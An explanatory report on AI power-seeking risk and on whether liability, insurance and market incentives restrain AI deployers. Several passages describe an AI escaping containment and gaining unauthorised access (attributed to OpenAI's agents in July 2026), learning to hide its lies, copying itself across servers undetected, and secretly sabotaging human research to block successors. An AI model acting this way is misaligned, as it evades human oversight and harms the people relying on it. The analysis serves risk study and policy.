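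### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in detail that AI systems could be dangerous because of their own aims, even without a self-improvement loop. He considers systems that outperform the best people at some task that brings power, such as hacking or military strategy, that can plan, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

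He then sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
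| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He treats these numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also says he may be biased, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. The calculation leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. A reader who thinks the first two premises are now settled, but accepts his other figures, would get about 10 per cent.

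None of Carlsmith's premises involves self-improvement. He disagrees with people who assume the danger requires very fast progress, an intelligence explosion, or one system far ahead of all others. He does think speed matters, mainly because slow progress would give people more time to correct failures before they became permanent. He also sees a very big difference between $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control.

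The claim that companies will rarely grant AI systems much power is an objection to premises 3 and 4. It is not an objection to premise 2, because Carlsmith uses "incentives" in an unusual way. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables. Liability and unhappy customers affect premise 3 by making a doubtful system less attractive to deploy, and premise 4 by giving companies a reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

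Carlsmith's figures already allow for these pressures, so a defender has to argue that the pressures are stronger than he thought. Halving the probabilities of premises 3 and 4 would reduce the total from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent through premise 4 alone would require that premise's probability to fall from 65 per cent to just over 1 per cent. That is a lot to expect of liability and commercial caution, because premise 4 is about some deployed systems, not typical ones, and a few reckless deployers could make it true.

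He worries that a system will do well in every test people think to give it, and be so useful that people find it hard to refuse. He doesn't expect companies to deploy systems that visibly misbehave. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees far cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in return for food. If a pandemic began and the chimpanzees could design a vaccine, people would face strong pressure to let them. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to those that accepted it. As people relied on the chimpanzees for more and more, the chimpanzees would eventually get a chance to take power for themselves.

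Premise 4 also requires people to respond badly to earlier, smaller failures, which Carlsmith calls warning shots. His examples include breaking out of a contained environment and getting unauthorised access to resources, and OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026. He thinks such warnings will help and that society may well correct the problem in time. After several nuclear accidents, for instance, countries such as the United States built less nuclear power than they otherwise might have.

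But a developer may correct the behaviour it saw without changing the aim behind it. A model that loses reward whenever someone catches it lying may learn to tell only lies that nobody will catch. More capable systems will also give fewer warnings, even if they are no safer, because they are better at predicting what people will notice. A long period without incidents after the events of July would therefore be hard to interpret.

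### Whether greater capability brings access

Suppose a self-improvement loop does speed up and produces a system far better than any person at research and planning. The system would still have to gain power over the world, and Carlsmith points out that this may be difficult. Its hacking would have to beat the defences of its time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. To get more chips, it might need a factory that costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide.

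Grace adds that some tasks leave little room for improvement. The weather is chaotic, so even a brilliant system probably couldn't predict it much further ahead than people can. In a contest, improvements on both sides may cancel out, as when an excellent AI prosecutor faces an excellent AI defence lawyer. She also argues that AI should be compared with people who use AI tools. An agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. A system could therefore become far more intelligent than any person without becoming far more powerful than people as a whole.

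Critics of this view doubt that people could withhold access for long. Karnofsky considers a world in which people try to do so by running human-level AI on only a tiny share of the available computers. Borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, he describes this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that found enough security holes could copy itself to other servers and recruit a few people to help it make money. From outside, this might look like an ordinary trading firm renting computers. The plan would be hard to carry out because the AI would have to avoid detection at every stage, but one success might be enough with so many idle computers available.

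Developers also have commercial reasons to give such a system access, and self-improvement itself requires some. AI systems that build their successors can already use the developer's chips and code and influence what those successors will be like. This still isn't control of a power station or an army, so self-improvement alone is not enough for a catastrophe. But self-improvement is unlikely to produce a vastly capable system with no access to anything.

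### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans offers an unusual reason why a self-improving AI might remain powerless: it might choose to. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models the paperclip machine in a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take the property of anyone weaker. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and the AI starts at 0. It can raise its strength to *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*). If a person of strength *s* owns *f*(*s*), the AI chooses the *y* that gives it the most resources after costs:

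∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

Suppose people own 100 units, spread evenly across the range, and reaching strength *y* uses 40*y*² units. Each small increase in strength then gains the AI more units than it uses, so the AI continues until *y* = 1, when it has taken all 100 units and has 60 left for making paperclips. If reaching strength *y* uses 80*y*² units instead, the AI stops at *y* = 0.625, when it has taken 62.5 units. These numbers are invented, but in the model the paperclip disaster can happen if gaining strength uses few enough units.

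Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources along with everyone else's. So a paperclip AI that had acquired five units through trade would never switch the specialist on, because it would lose those units and be unable to make any paperclips.

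In the model, the paperclip AI switches on AIs that specialise in research, because they cannot take anything from it. Capability can therefore keep growing while power does not. The paperclip AI gets all its resources through voluntary trade, and its existence leaves nobody worse off.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could order the specialist to hand over what it took and then stop. He doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be sure it had finished and might keep gathering power in case it was needed again. People face the same difficulty when they try to give an AI a safe goal.

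The model fails if an AI can learn to gain power by itself while keeping its original goal. Gans acknowledges that the disaster is then possible again, and says his paper is not a call for complacency. Today's agents don't fit the first assumption well, since the same general-purpose model can write software, break into a server and persuade a person. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without first having to build a specialist AI to break in. The model also leaves out the possibility that weaker agents join forces, or that a person deliberately switches on a power-seeking AI.

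### Salib's argument about successors

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI might refuse to start improving itself, because an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that a very capable AI threatens people. He calls Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them.

A paperclip AI might consider whether to build a better version of itself. If the successor has a different goal, the two will compete for resources. Copying the goal may not prevent this. If the original's goal is to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with an exact copy of that goal will maximise its own paperclips, and both will need the same metal.

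Even if the original instead trained its successor on the same measure of success, the successor could learn to value something that merely accompanied success in training. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

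The paperclip AI may have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learns to value casting it. The successor might make more paperclips, but the original would consider the successor a failure. Salib argues that an AI that retrained itself would face the same danger, because the retrained system might no longer share its goals.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. Salib expects it to understand the danger first, then learn how to improve AI, and only later learn how to keep an improved system aligned with its goals. His evidence is that most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment is easier than improving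 AI, AI systems would have no reason to stop, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

The argument is weakest for improvements that carry little risk. An AI could use faster chips or better software tools, or make temporary copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib answers that copies might compete with the original and that even a large increase in speed could change a system's priorities. But he accepts that better hardware is relatively safe. A series of fairly safe improvements could make an AI much more capable before it had to risk a dangerous one.

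The argument also applies only to an AI that has lasting goals and tries to protect them. A coding agent that only completes its assigned research task has no reason to refuse it. Salib concedes that people might use narrow systems of this kind to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger. He also reports that GPT-4 could already explain why an improved AI would threaten the original, which fits the order he expects. But newer models, which can presumably explain it at least as well, write code and help plan experiments for the companies building their successors. This suggests that today's models either lack goals they would try to protect or don't act on a danger they can describe.

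Even an AI that objected might be unable to stop the loop, because its developer could build the successor anyway. Salib answers that several AI systems could agree to hold back human research as well. They could corrupt the researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware. This might prevent an intelligence explosion, but only because the AI systems had secretly taken power over the company's research.

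## How liability affects what companies allow

The argument from power relies on the law to keep AI systems weak. If a company has to pay for the harm its agents do, it should be more careful about giving them wider permissions. This deterrent works fairly well for small harms but less well as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it has.

### When the threat of payment works

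In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy ruled out claims made after the trip. Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

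Liability worked here because the case was easy. Moffatt had a screenshot, a single company ran the chatbot, and the company could afford to pay. But few people go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If a chatbot misled a thousand customers this way and one of them sued, the airline would still gain money overall.

A company deciding whether to widen an agent's permissions can compare the gain, *B*, with the payment it expects to make. That payment depends on the chance of harm, *p*, and on the size of the harm, *H*, but the company can never pay more than some amount *A*. If it cares only about money, it grants the permission when

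*B* > *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

The table shows how this rule applies to a hypothetical company with $50 billion in assets. The company could earn an extra $20 million either by letting its agent move customers' money without approval or by letting the agent control part of an electricity grid.

| Invented case | Moving money | Controlling the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the company | $20 million | $20 million |
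| Chance of harm | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Size of the harm | $400 million | $1 trillion |
| Society's expected loss | $40 million | $100 million |
| Company's expected payment | $40 million | $5 million |
| Decision | Refuses | Grants |

In the first case, the company would bear the whole loss, so it refuses permission, which is also the best decision for society. In the second, it would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion of the $1 trillion loss, so its expected payment is only $5 million, and it grants the permission that is worse for society.

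### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay for the harm they cause and so have less to fear from a lawsuit. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might then spend too little on making it safe.

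In the grid example, the permission is bad for society if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 50,000, but the company refuses it only if the chance is above 1 in 2,500. Between those figures, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't stop the company from giving a permission that is bad for society. A company with more than $200 billion would have refused at 1 in 10,000, so very large companies have more reason to be careful than smaller ones.

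The threat of bankruptcy has two limits as a deterrent, though one commenter on a LessWrong post about AI liability thought it would deter Facebook well enough. A severe penalty that is very unlikely has a low expected cost, and bankruptcy doesn't get more severe as the harm grows. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the second point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill still more.

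The rule covers only money, but executives also act on conscience and concern for their careers. A manager may refuse to risk a city's power supply without calculating anything. That is a good reason to expect better behaviour than the rule predicts, but it isn't an effect of liability.

How well liability works also depends on the legal test. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that the negligence rule gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, since proper care frees them from liability.

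Suppose the company in the grid example could spend $4 million on a safety system that halves the chance of disaster, reducing society's expected loss by $50 million. Under strict liability, the system would reduce the company's expected payment from $5 million to $2.5 million, so the company wouldn't buy it. If a court would treat the system as part of proper care, buying it would eliminate the entire expected payment, so the company would buy it. This works only if the court can tell what proper care is, which is difficult with technology that its own makers don't fully understand.

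### Harm that never leads to a payment

A company that can afford to pay damages may still avoid paying them if victims lose in court. Suppose victims of the money-moving agent would win only 40 per cent of the time. The company's expected payment falls from $40 million to $16 million, so it now grants the permission.

Victims can lose because they can't show what the company did wrong. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that American victims generally have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. Courts don't count "never build or deploy the system" as one. This is a particular problem when an AI gains power gradually. If an electricity company widened its agent's permissions in twenty sensible steps, a victim of the resulting blackout may struggle to say which step was negligent.

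Several companies may also share the blame. After a blackout, the developer can blame the electricity company for giving the agent too much access, the electricity company can blame the developer for a faulty model, and both can blame a third firm whose software fed the agent bad data. Many legal systems deal with this through joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Another commenter on Weil's summary thought this would solve the problem of harms too large for one company to pay. Weil replied that it would increase the amount victims could recover by less than a factor of ten. If three companies with $50 billion each caused a $1 trillion disaster, victims could collect at most 15 per cent of their losses.

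Contracts can shift the cost to the customer. A software supplier often limits what it owes a business customer to the previous year's fees. If an electricity company pays a developer $2 million a year and a fault in the model causes the company a $400 million loss, the company bears $398 million of it under such a limit, so it has a strong reason to restrict the agent's permissions. But only the developer can retrain the model, and it has little reason to spend more than $2 million to prevent the fault. People outside the contract, such as a patient whose ventilator stopped, can still sue the developer, but the electricity company may have promised to cover the developer's costs.

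Weil observes that nobody can sue after human extinction. A slow loss of control would also be hard to sue over, even if the courts stay open. In the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, no one person would necessarily ever have an injury that a court would recognise.

A company can also make its rivals less careful without injuring anyone itself. In a blog post for LawAI, a research institute, Weil argues that if one developer's release pushes its rivals to hurry, it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold that developer liable for the harm that follows.

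### The law in December 2026

The biggest recent change in liability law is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes cloud software, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

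Under the directive, a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When judging this, courts must consider how the product may change as it continues to learn. If technical complexity makes the defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the company rebuts it. A court also presumes a defect if the company doesn't hand over relevant evidence when ordered to.

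The directive also deals with some of the other gaps. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and no contract can limit what they owe to an injured person. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the directive also removes earlier financial caps on liability. But victims still can't collect more from a company than it has. If a liable company is insolvent, the directive lets governments compensate victims through special schemes, but doesn't require them to.

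A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a lot for misalignment, because a developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed its model's real aims. However, a product counts as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and the defence must account for what was known throughout that period. A developer that kept updating a model after researchers had found a way to detect such aims would have a much weaker defence. Governments may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

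Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. So if an agent broke into a company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the company would have to rely on national law instead.

National adoption of the directive is also uneven, and people generally can't sue a private company under a directive until their country has written it into national law. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 countries started and 13 reporting no significant progress. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive Where Things Stand with Member State Transposition* lists Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain as countries with no known public progress. Ireland's government said it would meet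 the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not yet published a draft law.

Germany published its new product liability law on 27 October, and it applies from 9 December. The Bundestag's summary of the bill, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that it covers makers of AI systems. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order outsiders, such as suppliers, to disclose evidence. An independent expert can examine source code or training data without first showing it to the other side. The German parliament also asked the government to consider requiring insurance for the European representatives of foreign manufacturers and creating a privately financed compensation fund. These measures would help when companies can't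 pay damages, but the request isn't binding.

The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to bring. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in the second half of 2025 amid wider doubts about over-regulation. Claims outside the product directive therefore remain subject to each country's own rules. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products there too, but the proposal is only at the consultation stage.

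The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm done by AI, so most cases depend on state law. Weil says the usual rule is negligence, and that other legal scholars dispute this only in minor ways. Courts have some room to go beyond negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app. Since January 2026, defendants in California can't use the defense Air Canada tried, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

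Congress has considered both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish certain information about those products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would create a federal right to sue AI developers over defective products. Companies planning years ahead can't be sure which approach will win, and that uncertainty makes the threat of lawsuits harder to plan for.

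### What insurers cover

Insurance increases the amount a company can pay, but it can also create moral hazard, in which a company takes less care because somebody else will bear the loss. An insurer can counter this by charging more for risky behaviour, inspecting the company, or refusing to pay if the company breaks agreed safety rules.

In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover injuries and damage to other people's property. Each insurer decides whether to use the forms. British lawyers have seen signs of blanket exclusions too. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) warns that a broadly worded exclusion could apply whenever AI played any part in the harm. For instance, if a delivery driver hit a cyclist on a route planned by AI, the insurer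 might refuse to pay for what would otherwise be an ordinary road accident.

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August 2026 that cyber insurers were generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, rather than adding exclusions. That wording can be hard to apply, partly because it usually assumes an attacker. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent uses one of those flaws to move through the system and expose private data. No hacker is involved, and the initial access may have been authorised. Some insurers may also not count a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed.

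Cyber insurance is more likely to help the victim of an attack than the company whose agent carried it out. Stewarts explains that a typical policy pays the victim whether the intruder is a person or a program. The agent's operator may need a different policy, which usually pays only if someone claims the operator did something wrong. Showing that the agent "went rogue" probably won't be enough unless the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the attack.

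Whether an insurer pays anything can depend on how many events a company's losses count as. Suppose an agent makes 50 mistakes that cost $800,000 each. For each event, the company pays the first $1 million and its policy then pays up to $10 million. If the 50 mistakes count as one event, the insurer pays $10 million. If they count as 50 events, each falls below the $1 million threshold and the insurer pays nothing. But if each mistake cost $3 million, the company would do far better with separate events, because the insurer would pay up to $100 million instead of $10 million. Courts will have to decide whether thousands of actions by copies of one model count as one event or many.

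Insurers also fear that a fault in one widely used model could cause many losses at once, and Reuters reported that some were discussing targeted exclusions for this. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL offer specialist policies, but the AI risks Reuters lists for them include poor performance, false answers and copyright claims. Such cover is useful to an online shop, but these risks are much less severe than a catastrophe.

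### Who becomes more careful when insurers withdraw

An insurance exclusion can make a rich company more careful. The company with $50 billion refuses to let its agent move customers' money because it would have to pay the $400 million itself. If an insurer covered that loss and charged the same premium whatever the agent was allowed to do, the company would grant the permission and keep the $20 million.

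Smaller companies respond differently. Suppose a company with $5 million could gain $200,000 by granting a permission that carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm. It has three possible insurance arrangements.

| Insurance in the invented case | Cost to the company of granting the permission | Decision | Victims receive if harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI excluded | $50,000 expected payment | Grants | $5 million |
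| Full cover, same price whatever the agent may do | Nothing extra | Grants | $100 million |
| Full cover, priced according to the permission | $1 million extra premium | Refuses | No harm from this permission |

If the insurance excludes the harm, the company still takes the risk, and victims recover only 5 per cent of their losses. Full cover at a fixed price compensates victims but does not prevent the harm. The company refuses to grant the permission only when the insurer understands it and charges for it.

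Insurers probably can't do this well yet, because they have few past claims to learn from and the systems keep changing. Small companies also have little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 accident, 70 per cent of the premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear.

Insurance exclusions seem likely to make large deployers somewhat more careful about ordinary accidents, and to leave more victims of small deployers uncompensated. They do little about catastrophes, because the harm would exceed even a large company's assets. Verisk's forms are less than a year old, so these conclusions rest mostly on theory.

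*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a more hopeful view of insurers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but says it did not fund the research. He argues that insurers can act as private regulators, and cites cases in which they enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. He also cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged policyholders to hide information. He expects the benefit to be greatest for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers already punish a company whose product hurts them.

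Trout would prefer a single specialist insurer, ideally owned by the few large developers it insures, to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies leave out. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their disasters. He doesn't expect this to happen unless governments require it.

### Weil's proposals

Weil wants to change the law so that developers take the cost of a catastrophe into account before it happens. He would start with strict liability, which removes the need to prove that the developer was careless. American courts already apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and could decide that training and deploying unpredictable AI systems is also abnormally dangerous.

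Strict liability does nothing about harms too large for a company to pay for, so Weil also proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation. He would apply them to smaller accidents related to a possible catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make the amount a company expects to pay roughly equal to the harm it expects to cause.

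Suppose the grid example also includes a 1 per cent chance of a small accident that costs $10 million and has the same cause as the possible disaster. Society's expected loss from the disaster is $100 million. To make the company's expected payment match that loss, a court would have to charge it an extra $10 billion if the small accident happened, since 1 per cent of $10 billion is $100 million. The company could afford that, and it would now refuse the permission.

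But the $10 billion depends on a guess about an event that hasn't happened. If a jury thought the disaster was one-tenth as likely as it really was, it would add only $1 billion. Including the $5 million it already expects to lose in a disaster, the company's expected payment would be about $15 million, so it would grant the permission after all.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that punishing a company for harm that hasn't happened would be unprecedented and might violate the American constitution's guarantee of due process. It adds that small accidents reliably related to the catastrophe may be hard to find, and that the threat of punitive damages would send companies a noisy signal about which risks to reduce. The paper suggests that the government instead act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk, which would be clearer and involve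 fewer lawsuits. The government would still have to estimate the risk of the same unlikely disaster, but one expert body would probably do this more consistently than a series of juries.

Weil accepts that his plan would be a big change, because American law currently reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make that change. He also concedes that the threat of punitive damages might lead a company to eliminate small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Carlsmith has a similar worry about developers that correct a system's visible behaviour but leave its aims unchanged. Weil would therefore base the damages on how far the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger.

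In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) defends a central role for liability against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think it should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Each view allows some role for both liability and regulation. The case for regulation is stronger for rare, enormous harms, because a regulator can act before anyone is injured.

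Weil would also require developers to buy insurance before they train or deploy advanced systems, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then need to convince an insurer as well as itself that the system was safe enough. Shavell argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such a requirement tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't. The requirement may also keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

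*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on the precedent of nuclear power and recommends that developers be strictly liable for AI disasters and near-disasters, with compulsory insurance and a limit on the total they owe. Making the developer exclusively liable would settle who pays, and the limit would make the risk easier to insure. But any harm above the limit would again cost the developer nothing.

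These proposals work best if smaller accidents give warning of a catastrophe. In the grid example, the company can afford damages large enough to reflect the full risk only if the chance of the small accident is at least 1 in 500, or twenty times the chance of the disaster. If the chance of the small accident were 1 in 100,000, the damages would have to be $10 trillion. Weil agrees that his plan would work poorly if developers expected few such warnings, and says it isn't clear that any politically realistic policy would do much about risks that come with so little warning. Compulsory insurance might help with executives who underestimate the danger, but an insurer has no more financial reason than a developer to worry about a disaster if nobody would be left to make a claim.

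## What commercial incentives lead companies to allow

A badly behaved agent can cost a company money even without a lawsuit, because the company has to repair the damage and may lose customers who hear about it. Companies therefore have a reason to keep an agent's permissions narrow, even where lawsuits are unlikely and insurance covers little. But narrow permissions also cost money, because staff must do whatever the agent isn't allowed to do and check much of what it is allowed to do. The argument from power holds only if bad behavior would cost most companies more than narrow permissions do, and if this remains true as agents improve.

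### When checking stops paying

Suppose the electricity company's agent writes work orders for repair crews, and an engineer reads each order before it goes out. Reading one costs the company $1 of her time, and she catches half the mistakes. An ordinary mistake, such as sending a crew to the wrong street, costs $100. One order in a billion would cause a blackout that costs the company $100 million, which adds 10 cents to the expected cost of every order.

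If *e* is the share of orders with an ordinary mistake, checking an order saves the company on average

½ × ($100 × *e* + $0.10)

and the check pays for itself when this is more than $1.

| Orders with an ordinary mistake | Average saving from one check | Does a $1 check pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.05 | Yes |
| 3% | $1.55 | Yes |
| 1% | $0.55 | No |
| 0.1% | $0.10 | No |

The company stops checking once ordinary mistakes fall below 1.9 per cent of orders, even though a blackout is still as likely and as costly per order as before. The company was paying the engineer mainly to catch wrong streets, and the agent now rarely gets the street wrong.

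Whether that is a bad decision depends on how much of the blackout's cost the company bears. If the whole cost is $100 million, the company is right to stop checking, since each check would cost $1 and save 55 cents or less. If the blackout does $10 billion of harm and the company pays only $100 million of it, each check is worth more than $5 to society, however rare the wrong streets become.

A company has reason to drop human review sooner if the reviewer misses most mistakes. If the engineer caught only 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers did in Anthropic's study of approvals, the check would cost more than it saved once the agent's error rate fell below about 7 per cent. An automated check that cost one cent an order and caught 89 per cent of mistakes would be worth buying even if the agent never made an ordinary mistake, because it would save about nine cents an order by preventing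 blackouts. So a company that gives up on human review has good reason to replace it with automated review. Automated review makes a blackout less likely if it can recognise a dangerous order, but the agent still has the permission to cause one.

Narrow permissions cost a company more as its AI agents become able to do more work. An agent that isn't allowed to order parts has to wait for someone who is, and a more capable agent could have finished more work in that time.

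### Why careless companies might lose

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, based partly on the history of self-driving cars. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares four companies. Waymo expanded conservatively, volunteered information about safety and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results, and Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. By early 2025, when the essay came out, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to shut down and Uber had been forced to sell its unit. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but it was too early to tell how much its attitude would hurt its business.

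Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to these results. Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, and safety was also a factor in Uber's failure.

Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla doesn't clearly fit the pattern. The Cruise case is also only partly about the market, because regulators could revoke the company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role as small but helpful, with the threat of revocation always in the background. A company generally needs no licence to connect an agent to its payment system. The comparison is decent evidence that careless companies lose where accidents are public and a regulator can stop them, but weaker evidence about ordinary office software.

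They have other evidence that organisations are cautious when the stakes are high. In earlier work they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these used simple statistical methods that are decades old. They argue that a major reason is that complex models are hard to test under every condition they will meet. A tool that the health software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Failures like that give hospitals a reason to be careful, but they also show that faulty tools can end up in use.

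Grace observes in her AI Impacts essay that employers often prefer workers who predictably follow the rules to workers who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI agent that produces unwelcome surprises is worth less to customers for the same reason. But she adds that companies will probably still choose systems that pursue their goals more single-mindedly than is best for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people and companies might not pay enough to prevent them.

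### Why careful companies might lose

Sotala expected the fear of a costly malfunction to restrain large, established companies, but expected start-ups to be tempted to take the risk because they have less to lose. Suppose a plan to hand a business over to AI agents has a 10 per cent chance of gaining $100 million and a 90 per cent chance of destroying the company. For a start-up worth $1 million, the plan gains $9.1 million on average. For a company worth $1 billion, it loses $890 million on average. If enough start-ups try it, one will probably succeed, and the established companies will then have to compete with it.

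Sotala pointed out that trading firms went on trusting their algorithms after Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012. This is fair evidence that a large possible loss doesn't by itself stop automation when profits are high. It is weaker evidence about AI agents in general. Trading firms risk money as part of their ordinary business, so they are a poor guide to how a hospital would behave. Knight Capital also bore the loss itself, and companies have the strongest reason to prevent that kind of harm.

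Once a rival hands control to AI systems, established companies may have little choice but to do the same. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that competition can push companies to hand over control even if their managers would prefer not to.

In a hypothetical example, two delivery firms each earn $10 million a year while their staff check their AI agents' work. If one firm drops the checks and cuts its prices, it earns $14 million and its rival earns $5 million. If both drop them, lower prices and extra accidents leave each with $9 million. Each firm earns more by dropping the checks whatever the other does, so both drop them and both end up poorer. With a $5 million penalty for dropping the checks, each firm would earn more by keeping them. A firm that dropped them alone would earn $9 million instead of $10 million,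 and a firm whose rival had already dropped them would earn $4 million by doing the same and $5 million by keeping them.

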